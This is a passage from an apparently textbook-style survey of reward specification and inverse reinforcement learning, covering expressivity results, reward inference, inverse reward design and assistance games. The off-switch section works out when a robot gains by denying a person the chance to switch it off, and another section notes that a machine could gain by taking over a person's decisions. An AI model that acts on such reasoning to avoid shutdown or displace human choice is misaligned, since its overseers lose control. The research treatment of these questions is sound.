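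This notation can express some goals that Markov rewards cannot. For example, suppose a robot beside a door goes through it with probability p at each step. If p is above 0, even one in a million, the robot will eventually go through with probability 1, but if p is 0 it never will. The formula "eventually through the door" therefore scores every positive p as 1 and p = 0 as 0. A discounted sum of rewards cannot jump like this, because a slight change in the policy changes its value only slightly. However, a formula that is only true or false cannot express that breaking one decoration is bad and breaking ten is worse.

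### Seventeen ways to specify an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 formalisms for specifying objectives. Each formalism can rank the policies in an environment in various ways. One formalism can express another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. The researchers determined whether the first formalism can express the second for each of the 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself.

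For many pairs of formalisms, neither can express everything the other can. For example, reward machines, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express rankings that the other two cannot. Average reward ignores any difference confined to the beginning of a run, so it cannot favour a robot that does well early and then behaves like all the others. Even a formalism that can give any number to any complete trajectory cannot express the goal of reaching an outcome with a probability of at least 50 percent without preferring any higher probability, because a higher score for the outcome always makes a higher probability better.

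A few formalisms can express nearly everything. One is a ranking of all policies, which covers every case by definition but leaves the designer to produce the ranking. Another combines many reward functions, and may need one for every possible transition to reach its full expressive power. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 40,000 reward functions. Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They proved the expressiveness results, but they only suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable, and did not study how hard each one is to optimise. Their comparison also covers only policies that depend solely on the current state, and some of the results change for policies with memory.

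A designer who needs only a little more than a Markov reward has better options. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) list several notations that they rate as more expressive and that still work with dynamic programming, a standard method for calculating good policies step by step. These include average reward, risk-sensitive goals and goals with constraints, such as the parcel firm's limit. That rating is too generous for average reward, because Subramani and colleagues found rankings that ordinary Markov rewards can express but average reward cannot.

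### Incommensurable goods

Some critics object to the axioms themselves. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that completeness requires a preference or indifference between every pair of experiences. Some philosophers think that happiness and justice are not comparable, and it is hard to see what common scale could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Anyone who writes down a Markov reward assumes that all such experiences can be compared.

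A numerical reward can represent two options as equally good, but it cannot represent them as incomparable, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Suppose someone has no preference between a walk on the beach and a breakfast. If they find the two equally good, adding five minutes to the walk should make them prefer it, but if they find the two incomparable, they may still have no preference.

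*Three Dogmas* also criticises the independence axiom, citing the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people's answers violate the axiom. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence that people's behaviour is distinct from their goals. People can make mistakes about lotteries, but this reply does not apply to the parcel firm, which fully understood its options.

The usual answer to examples of inexpressible goals is to give the agent more memory or a richer state. This works for the two rooms and the coffee, and Bowling and colleagues note that it also works for a goal that penalises variation in the total reward. The added memory can be small. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) shows that one extra number per objective is enough to combine objectives that discount the future at different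 rates. Storing the full history would be impractical, since 10 states and 4 actions can give on the order of 14²⁰, or about 8 × 10²², possibilities over 20 steps.

These repairs all fix violations of temporal indifference. A richer state can also help with some comparisons by recording the context of a choice. For example, whether a stick is greater than a billiard ball depends on whether length or mass matters. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that the state can include context-dependent weightings, but argue that completeness and independence still fail for living things. Completeness fails because evolution produces grass and grasshoppers without ranking one above the other, and independence fails because an animal has to find food while keeping its risk within a limit it can survive.

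The case of grass and grasshoppers is a weak objection to reward as an engineering tool, because a designer can rank the outputs of a single system even if evolution provides no ranking of species. The argument about risk is stronger, because it depends on the same arithmetic as the parcel firm's limit. Adding memory solves that problem only if the firm changes its goal, for instance to a cap of 365 broken parcels a year, with a counter in the state. The firm may have wanted such a cap all along, but someone would have to confirm that with the firm.

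### From an existing reward to a written one

Abel and Ho suggest treating rewards like sentences in a language. The numbers are the syntax, and the meaning is the ranking of policies that they produce. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. Different reward functions can therefore mean the same thing, which makes it harder to infer a reward from behaviour. On this view, a notation can be unable to express a goal, awkward to compute with, or poor at combining goals, such as running a marathon and avoiding injury. Abel and Ho add that researchers who start from preferences have so far paid little attention to how long the descriptions of those preferences must be.

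Proving that a suitable reward exists doesn't identify it. Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for building the reward from preferences. It is efficient in the sense that its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible combinations of observation and action. But it needs to compare all of these combinations and find the odds at which one is as good as a gamble between others. If the agent's observations are black-and-white images of just 10 by 10 pixels, about 10³⁰ different observations are possible. Abel and colleagues also have an efficient procedure, but Alice has to supply the list of acceptable policies, and in an environment with 100 states and 4 actions she would be choosing from about 10⁶⁰ policies.

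Reward machines and temporal logic need what *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) calls a labelling function, which takes each transition and outputs which relevant events have occurred. "Decoration broken" is easy to put in a formula, but somebody still has to write software that recognises a broken decoration.

Hand-written rewards can fail to produce the intended behaviour even in tiny environments. Abel and colleagues tested a 4-by-3 grid with a flag, a fire and a floor on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. They wanted the agent to learn either of two policies that are extremely careful near the fire. The usual reward, +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different policies, while a reward calculated from the two acceptable policies led to the intended behaviour. They could calculate this reward only because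 they already knew exactly which behaviour they wanted.

Learning the reward from people means nobody has to write the numbers, but it does not automatically remove the limits on what those numbers can express. Subramani and colleagues note that many reward models, including the one used to train the backflip, give a number to each transition and so assume that a Markov reward can capture the task.

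These limits hardly matter for a single essay. If the whole essay counts as one action, a Markov reward can give each pair of request and essay its own number. It can therefore reproduce any marks a teacher might give, even though the teacher cannot write the reward function down.

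## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Someone who cannot write down a reward may still know how to act well. A good driver balances speed against the distance to the car in front, keeps away from pedestrians and doesn't change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng (2004) remark in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for "driving well". They can name the true reward in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but don't know how to calculate it from the state of the road.

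Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. The designers first record demonstrations, such as a hundred drives by one driver. They then assume a model of how she chooses, for instance that she always takes the best action available. Software searches for a reward function that would lead such a chooser to drive as she did, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy on it. Plain imitation copies her actions without inferring a reward, but it gives little guidance in situations she never met. A reward function can score those situations too, and a system that pursues it well might drive better than she does.

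### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards fit a demonstrator who never makes mistakes, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Suppose the reward R(s) depends only on the current state s, and write a₁ for whatever action the demonstrator takes there. Songhwai Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from the definition of an optimal policy. The action a₁ is a best choice if the states it leads to are worth at least as much, on average, as those that any other action a leads to:

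Σ P(s′|s, a₁)·V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s, a)·V(s′)

Here V(s′) is the average return from s′ onwards if the demonstrator carries on as before. The immediate reward drops out because it is the same for every action in s. The values V depend on the rewards in turn. If P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for the two actions, R is the list of rewards and I is the identity matrix, solving for V gives

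(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

for every other action a.

Suppose a woman can spend each hour at home or in the park, and she always goes to the park and stays there. With γ = 0.9, being in the park is worth 10·R(park) and being at home is worth R(home) + 9·R(park), so the condition reduces to R(park) ≥ R(home). Park and home rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition whatever the demonstrator does, because both sides are then zero, but it gives a robot no reason to go to the park.

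Ng and Russell therefore added a preference for rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work in economics and machine learning, report the main objection, which is that margin methods treat the demonstration as clearly best when real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. If the woman leaves the park for home even once, all her choices are optimal only if R(park) = R(home), which makes the margin zero.

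### Matching features instead of finding the reward

Abbeel and Ng aimed only for a policy as good as the expert's, so they didn't have to pick the right reward. They described each state by a list of features φ(s), such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, and assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of these, w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. A policy's feature expectations, μ, are the average discounted totals of the features over an episode, so the policy's value is w·μ. If an expert's totals are 6 for the middle lane and 0.5 for tailgating, a learner with the same totals does exactly as well as the expert, whatever the penalty for tailgating.

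The algorithm starts with a random policy. It looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy so far by the widest margin, trains an optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It repeats these steps until no weights give the expert a margin of more than a chosen ε. At that point, some policy in the collection comes within ε of the expert, whatever the true weights are. The designers can test the policies and pick one, or the software can choose among them at random before each episode, with probabilities that bring the average totals close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm stops after a limited number of rounds, and that the number of demonstrations it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

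The weights the learner finds may be very different from the expert's. The guarantee also depends on the list of features, which somebody has to write. If the expert slows down near schools and no feature registers schools, the learner can match the expert's total for every feature and still drive past schools at full speed. Abbeel and Ng showed that the loss is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features leave out, but nobody can determine the size of that part from the demonstrations.

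### Maximum entropy and the noisily rational chooser

Many different policies can have the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose between them by entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Of all the distributions over paths that match the demonstrator's totals, they take the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preferences beyond those in the totals. When the outcome of each action is certain, it has the form

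P(path) = e^(R(path)) / Z

where R(path) is the total reward along the path and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and an extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

When this formula is used to describe a person, it is called the noisily rational or Boltzmann model. The person usually picks the better option, often makes minor mistakes and seldom makes serious ones. Rawat and Rust show that economists had reached almost the same formula from different assumptions. In the economists' models, people always choose what is best for them, but their choices look random to an observer who cannot see all their reasons, such as an errand on the way.

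To fit the weights, the software compares the demonstrator's feature totals with the totals that the current weights predict. If taxi drivers make three left turns per trip and the model predicts five, training lowers the weight on left turns. Training stops when the totals agree.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained a model on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of the remaining 7,403 from the start and the destination.

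| Model of the driver | Average share of the route predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Chooses noisily at each junction | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The model in the third row has an odd side effect. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first road. A driver who chooses noisily at each junction takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. The maximum-entropy model assigns each route a probability of one third.

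The improvement over the fastest route is modest, and the experiment tests only how well the inferred reward predicts routes. Later systems are much larger. Rawat and Rust describe a system for Google Maps that learned a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. They believe it is the largest published application of the method.

### A walker with two routes

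A simple case shows how much the answer depends on the assumed chooser. A walker can go to work along a main road or take a longer route through a park, and she takes the longer route three times in four. Assume that she is noisily rational with a sharpness β, a number that says how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost never errs. The odds of the longer route are then

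P(long)/P(short) = e^(β·(R(long) − R(short))) = 3

so the reward gap, R(long) − R(short), is ln 3 / β, or about 1.10/β. If β is 1, the gap is 1.10. If β is 0.1, she is a careless chooser who must like the park a great deal to choose it so often, and the gap is 11. If β is 10, the gap is only 0.11. Watching her for another year would establish the odds more exactly, but it would not reveal β.

The size of the gap matters only when the robot has to weigh her pleasure against something else, not when it is just choosing between these two routes for her. Suppose the longer route delays a parcel, and the delay counts as a loss of 2 on the same scale. The robot should then take the main road if the gap is 1.10 and the park if the gap is 11.

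If β is −1, the walker tends to pick the route she likes less, and the gap becomes −1.10. People do reliably act against their own preferences in some situations, though it seems odd for a walk to work. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, cite research on simulated agents looking for somewhere to eat. One kind of agent plans to go to a vegetarian café but gives in to temptation when it passes close to a doughnut shop. After enough visits, an observer who assumes that all mistakes are random will conclude that the agent prefers doughnuts.

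### Rewards that no observation can tell apart

Even an observer who knows β exactly cannot always recover the reward. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and add

γ·h(next state) − h(current state)

to the reward for each step. Over a long episode the added terms cancel out except for −h(start), which is the same whatever the demonstrator does. This is potential-based shaping, which would have stopped the boat from circling without changing which policy is best. For an observer the same property is a nuisance, since it means that infinitely many rewards lead to identical behaviour.

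Suppose a man crosses a bridge to a café and has lunch there. His real reward is 1 for eating and 0 for everything else. Let h be 1 in the café and 0 elsewhere, and ignore discounting. The adjusted reward is then 1 for crossing the bridge, 0 for eating and −1 for leaving the café hungry. Both rewards predict that he will cross the bridge and eat. Now the city rebuilds the bridge so that it leads to a car park. A robot with the real reward will look for another way to the café. A robot with the adjusted reward will still earn 1 for crossing to the car park if the software has attached that reward to the act of crossing.

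Rawat and Rust point out that the logarithm of the demonstrator's own choice probabilities, used as a reward, always fits the behaviour perfectly, but it combines what he enjoys now with what he expects later. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to infer from only 300 independent probabilities, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Economists often supply the missing information by assuming that they know the reward for one action in each state. In a study of people reading serial fiction, for instance, the researchers set the reward for quitting to zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the inferred reward can still fit all the data, but its predictions for new conditions may be wrong.

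Another remedy is to watch the same person in different surroundings. If the man stops crossing the bridge once it leads to a car park, he did not care about crossing itself. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assumed that people choose noisily, as in maximum-entropy models. They proved that two sufficiently different environments, or two different discount factors, are then enough to recover the reward up to a constant. Rawat and Rust add that, with limited data, the error also depends on how much the environments differ. Some predictions about new conditions hold for every reward that fits the observed behaviour, so an observer does not always need to know which reward is right.

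Software can also try to separate the two parts while it learns. One method, adversarial imitation, trains a classifier to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the learner for fooling it. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Justin Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged "ant". An ant trained by adversarial imitation failed completely after the researchers disabled two of its legs. A related method fits a shaping term alongside the reward, then discards the shaping term. The damaged ant learned to crawl with the remaining reward. The proof that this method recovers the true reward requires an environment without randomness and a reward that depends only on the state.

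### Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result

All these remedies assume that the observer knows how the person chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits if p(R) is the policy the person follows.

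For any reward R, there is a planner that ignores R and outputs the observed behaviour, so behaviour alone rules out no reward. Suppose a machine guesses the reward and acts on it in a new task, where the best policy for R earns 10 and the worst earns −10. Under the opposite reward, −R, which fits the behaviour equally well, the first policy earns −10 and the second earns 10. A policy that earns 0 under R also earns 0 under −R, so it falls 10 short of the best either way. Any policy that does better under one reward does worse under the other. The machine therefore cannot guarantee a shortfall smaller than 10, which is half of the largest possible shortfall, 20. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this bound for all such tasks, and it holds even if the machine can already predict everything the person will do.

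Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, does not help here. Three ways to explain the behaviour of a woman called Ann illustrate this, with simplicity measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair.

| Planner | Reward | What a machine trained on the reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does what Ann does | 0 everywhere | Anything |
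| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ann does, 0 for anything else | Copy Ann |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ann does, 0 for anything else | Avoid whatever Ann does |

All three explanations in the table fit perfectly, and each takes only a few lines of code beyond a description of Ann's behaviour. A sensible explanation is longer because it has to include more, for instance that Ann wants to be on time but underestimates traffic. It is also hardly any shorter than the reversed version, in which Ann wants to be late and plans badly in the opposite way, because a minus sign adds almost no code.

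Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the argument about length depends partly on the programming language and assumes that no simple rule leads from Ann's behaviour to a list of her mistakes. If there were such a rule, the sensible explanation might be about as short as the others. The proof that every reward fits does not depend on this assumption.

### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind iterated amplification, describes a similar difficulty that remains even without practical obstacles. He imagines that we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and that we must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy goal inference problem and considers it wide open.

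A machine that copies a person's choices will perform exactly as well as the person. To do better, it needs to know which choices are mistakes, so the model of human error determines everything it does differently. Ordinary training cannot supply this model, because it favours accurate predictions, and the explanation that a chess player blundered away her queen predicts the same move as the explanation that she wanted to lose it.

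Limits on thinking explain some mistakes. If a man bets on the millionth digit of pi and loses, a model that gives him unlimited computing power implies that he wanted to lose, but a model that limits how far he can calculate avoids that conclusion. Christiano argues, however, that human decisions come from a complicated mess of interacting processes, and that describing how they depart from rationality would be about as hard as writing a full model of human behaviour. He accepts that simple error models have been good enough in narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would be for designing a city or running a company.

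Armstrong and Mindermann describe another risk, which applies to machines that do have a model of human error. Suppose Ann's own choices score 60 on her true reward and perfect choices would score 100. A machine that maximises her reward and can control her behaviour gains 40 by taking over her decisions. The pair (p, R) does not represent her wish to decide for herself unless somebody includes it in R.

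### Assumptions about human mistakes

People infer each other's wishes all the time, so the problem cannot be as hopeless in practice as the theorem might suggest. Armstrong and Mindermann think people do this using shared assumptions. They call an assumption normative if it distinguishes two pairs that produce the same behaviour. Their example is a contestant in a spelling contest who gets a letter wrong, curses, calls himself an idiot and blushes. Without such assumptions, an observer sees these reactions as just more actions, but if the observer assumes that embarrassment is a sign of having missed a goal, they are evidence that he wanted to spell the word correctly.

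Even a few assumptions of this kind might help a lot. People largely agree about which actions are irrational, and once the assumptions are made, preferring simpler explanations becomes useful again. For example, it is simpler to suppose that nearly all embarrassment has the same meaning than to interpret each blush separately. But a machine must not confuse embarrassment, which is only a sign, with the goal itself, or it will try to prevent embarrassment. Other projects use further kinds of evidence, such as the reward that a designer wrote (inverse reward design) or a person's interaction with a machine (assistance games).

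Observing more environments helps against shaping but does not help here, because a walker who likes the park and chooses well will behave in every city exactly like one who hates the park and reliably chooses badly. The successful experiments rely on a short list of possible planners. The doughnut shop experiment inferred preferences and biases together fairly well, but it considered only six kinds of planner, and none of them pursued the opposite of what it wanted.

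*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) summarises several attempts to have software learn a demonstrator's biases. Researchers inferred rewards more accurately when they let the software learn the demonstrator's false beliefs about how a system responds. Others tried to learn biases in general from demonstrations of many similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. One group found that a demonstrator with a known bias can reveal more about the reward than a perfect one.

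### How accurate the model of the person has to be

No model of human choice will ever be perfect, so Hong and colleagues asked how a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model gives exactly the person's choice probabilities and grows as the model's probabilities move further from the person's.

The first theorem by Hong and colleagues covers tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel by any angle. For any set of demonstrations and any model of how people choose, there is a possible person whose choice probabilities match the model arbitrarily closely but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error in the reward's parameters is more than half the largest possible. To construct this person, they changed the probabilities only at the exact actions in the demonstrations.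 A real person is unlikely to have such a bias, which would mean, for example, favouring a steering angle of 12.31 degrees but almost never choosing 12.32.

The second theorem excludes such cases. It requires, roughly, that raising the reward for an option never makes a person less inclined to choose it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. Under this condition

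average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) · average divergence

where c is a constant that depends on how strongly the choices respond to the reward. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the error. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails, so it does not hold for everyone who behaves naturally.

The guarantee can be very weak in numbers. For people who undervalue the future, the theory limits the divergence to

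2·A·R_max·|γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where A is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and the real discount factors. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, an assumed factor of 0.99 and a real one of 0.95, the limit is 640. That is too loose to reassure anyone.

The experiments were more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and put them in small grids with a goal, some lava and a less valuable stopping place on the way. The error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the divergence. The researchers then asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers blended the players' real behaviour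 into a model that assumed near-perfect play. But the software had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. The theory also assumes that only one reward fits the data, which rules out the ambiguity of the café and the bridge.

### Imperfect demonstrators and sets of rewards

Another way to handle ambiguity is to keep every reward that fits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be an expert. For each demonstrator, someone declares a limit ε on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The software keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit.

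Take a single choice between soup, pasta and salad, with rewards that add up to 1. One customer always orders soup and falls at most 0.1 short of the best choice. Another always orders pasta and falls at most 0.3 short. A reward of 1 for soup and 0 for the rest fits the first customer, but it would put the second a full point short, so the software discards it. Each new customer can only shrink the set. In tasks with many steps, a new demonstrator is certain to shrink it if

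ε < (share of time spent on new state–action pairs) / (number of pairs already visited)

If earlier demonstrators have visited 200 pairs and the new one spends 40 percent of the time on other pairs, the declared shortfall must be below 0.002. This is less strict than it looks, because the rewards add up to 1 over all pairs and so average only 0.0025 in a task with 400 pairs.

Kim and colleagues proved two limits on how far the surviving rewards can be from those that fit an ideal demonstrator. The first is small if some mixture of the actual demonstrators behaves almost ideally. If the mixture's visits differ from the ideal ones by 0.05 in total and its average shortfall is 0.02, then ideal behaviour is at most 0.07 below the best under any surviving reward. The second limit applies even if no demonstrator is nearly ideal, as long as the demonstrators fail in enough different ways to rule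 out each wrong reward.

Maximum entropy can do worse with such data because it tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes. Kim and colleagues constructed cases in which the limit on their method's error can be made as small as one likes, while maximum entropy and a method based on ranking the demonstrators both stay wrong by a fixed amount. These cases prove that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. They report that their method also worked better than the baselines in grid worlds and in fine-tuning language models, where the human raters who provide the data differ in skill.

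The set still contains unhelpful reward functions. One that rewards soup, pasta and salad equally fits both customers, just as a reward of zero everywhere fitted the woman in the park, and the researchers need additional rules to exclude such functions. Someone also has to supply the declared shortfalls. If they are too small, the software may discard the true reward, and if they are too large, it discards very little. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the shortfalls are normative assumptions, because they can't be learned by watching the customers order.

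## Treating the stated objective as evidence

The CoastRunners agent was trained with the game's score as its final objective, but the score could have been treated as evidence of what its designers wanted. Software can infer which goals would lead someone to choose a particular reward function, much as it can infer a driver's goals from her choice of route. A system built this way stays uncertain about its objective while it acts, which can give it a reason to be careful, ask questions or let people stop it.

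### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that a designer picks a reward because it produces good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. The reward she writes is the proxy, w̃, and the one she really wants is the true reward, w*. Both are lists of weights on features, such as the number of steps on grass. In the training environment M, the proxy leads to behaviour with average feature totals φ̃. The probability that she writes this proxy is then proportional to (∝) an exponential:

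P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ e^(β·w*·φ̃)

Here w*·φ̃ is the value of the behaviour by her true standards, and β says how reliably she picks a good proxy. This is the noisily rational model again, applied to someone who is choosing a reward. The robot knows the proxy and has to infer the true reward, so it turns the formula round with Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating probabilities on evidence:

P(w* = w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · e^(β·w·φ̃) / Z(w)

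P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before the robot sees the proxy. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy she could have written, so that a reward doesn't look likely just because it scores everything highly. Computing Z exactly takes too long because it requires working out the behaviour that each alternative proxy produces. The researchers either used a sample of alternatives or treated the behaviour the proxy produced in training as expert demonstrations and ran maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

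Suppose Alice is programming a robot to reach a target. In her training environment it can take a short route over grass or a longer one over dirt, and her proxy sends it over dirt. If she cares about the grass, the dirt route is worth 3 more to her. If she doesn't, the grass route is worth 1 more because it is shorter. With β = 1 and one possible proxy for each route, she would write the dirt proxy with probability 0.95 if she cares about the grass and 0.27 if she doesn't. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, the robot now assigns probability 0.78 to her caring about the grass.

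Then the robot is deployed and encounters lava. The training environment had none, so a robot trained there on any proxy would have taken zero steps on lava, and the lava term in w·φ̃ is zero whatever its weight. The proxy is therefore no evidence about the true weight for lava. If the prior gives equal probability to weights of −10, 0 and 10 for each step on lava, those probabilities stay the same, even if Alice's proxy gives lava a weight of 0.

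Uncertainty alone does not protect the robot. The three weights average 0, so a robot that maximises its average reward will walk straight across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case, using the lowest reward among a sample of plausible ones at each step. Each step on lava then lowers the total reward by 10, and the robot takes any detour that lowers it less than crossing would.

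*Inverse Reward Design* tested its method on small maps, with no lava in training and 5 percent lava afterwards, and counted how often the robot entered the lava. In one version, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training but disagreed about lava, which one read as the target and the other as grass. In another, the robot saw only 50 raw measurements for each square and had no lava detector. The robot entered lava less often with inverse reward design than when it took the proxy literally. All the methods did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

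A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

### Assistance games

A robot that asks questions needs a model of someone who can answer them. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game with two players, a human and a robot, who share an environment and see each other's actions. A parameter θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over its possible values. At each step both players earn the same reward

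R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state and a_H and a_R are their actions. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. The robot's objective is always to increase the human's reward, although it cannot calculate that reward without knowing θ. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, and should not start wanting coffee itself. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or the human to teach, because both raise the shared reward.

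Suppose a robot is making a drink for a guest and is 70 percent sure that she wants coffee rather than tea. The right drink is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0. Making coffee straight away scores 7 on average. Asking first scores 10 − c, where c is the points lost by bothering her, so asking is better if c is below 3. If the robot is 95 percent sure, making coffee scores 9.5 on average, so c has to be below 0.5. Asking also helps less if she would enjoy the wrong drink almost as much. If that drink is worth 8, a question can gain at most 0.6, even when the robot is only 70 percent sure.

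Waiting for permission works in a similar way. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot has a plan worth U to a person. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and give her the chance to switch it off. The gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead. Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once earns 4 on average. If she stops only harmful plans, waiting earns 7, so Δ is 3. The researchers proved that Δ is never negative when the person always decides correctly, and that it is positive as long as the plan might turn out either good or bad. It falls to zero as the robot becomes certain.

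But people make mistakes. If she decides wrongly one time in ten, waiting earns 6, which is still better than the 4 from acting. If the robot is 95 percent sure the plan is good, however, acting earns 9 and waiting only 8.5, so the robot does better by not giving her the choice. This can be the right decision. For example, a self-driving car with an unaccompanied toddler inside should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers could make the robot less certain than the evidence justifies, so that it defers more often, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes it less useful, especially when it has many options.

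### Teaching the robot

The human in an assistance game also has a reason to behave differently. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a woman makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ.

If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1.00, so she would make two staples if working alone. But the robot would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

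This is a problem for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people demonstrate a task by doing it as well as they can. The researchers compared expert demonstrations with teaching demonstrations in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The expert typically went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher also visited other good spots. The robot learned more from the teaching demonstrations, although a program produced them rather than real people.

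Teaching works only if both sides understand the signals the same way. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot should conclude from a person's action depends on her entire policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that signalling strategies can be as efficient as possible when the two sides match and arbitrarily bad when they don't.

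### From toy games to Minecraft

Finding the best strategies for two players with private information is extremely hard in general. Assistance games are easier because only θ is private, which makes it possible to treat the pair as one planner who instructs both. But each instruction to the human must specify an action for every possible θ. With 10 possible goals and 5 human actions, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible instructions at each step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. Even so, experiments mostly used small grids and a handful of goals.

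*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees the blueprint of a house and starts to build it, and the assistant has to help without seeing the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong change.

An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, built at most about 7 percent of the house, even with extra help. Its reward was very noisy because it also depended on the human's actions, and because a sensible guess about the blueprint could still be wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

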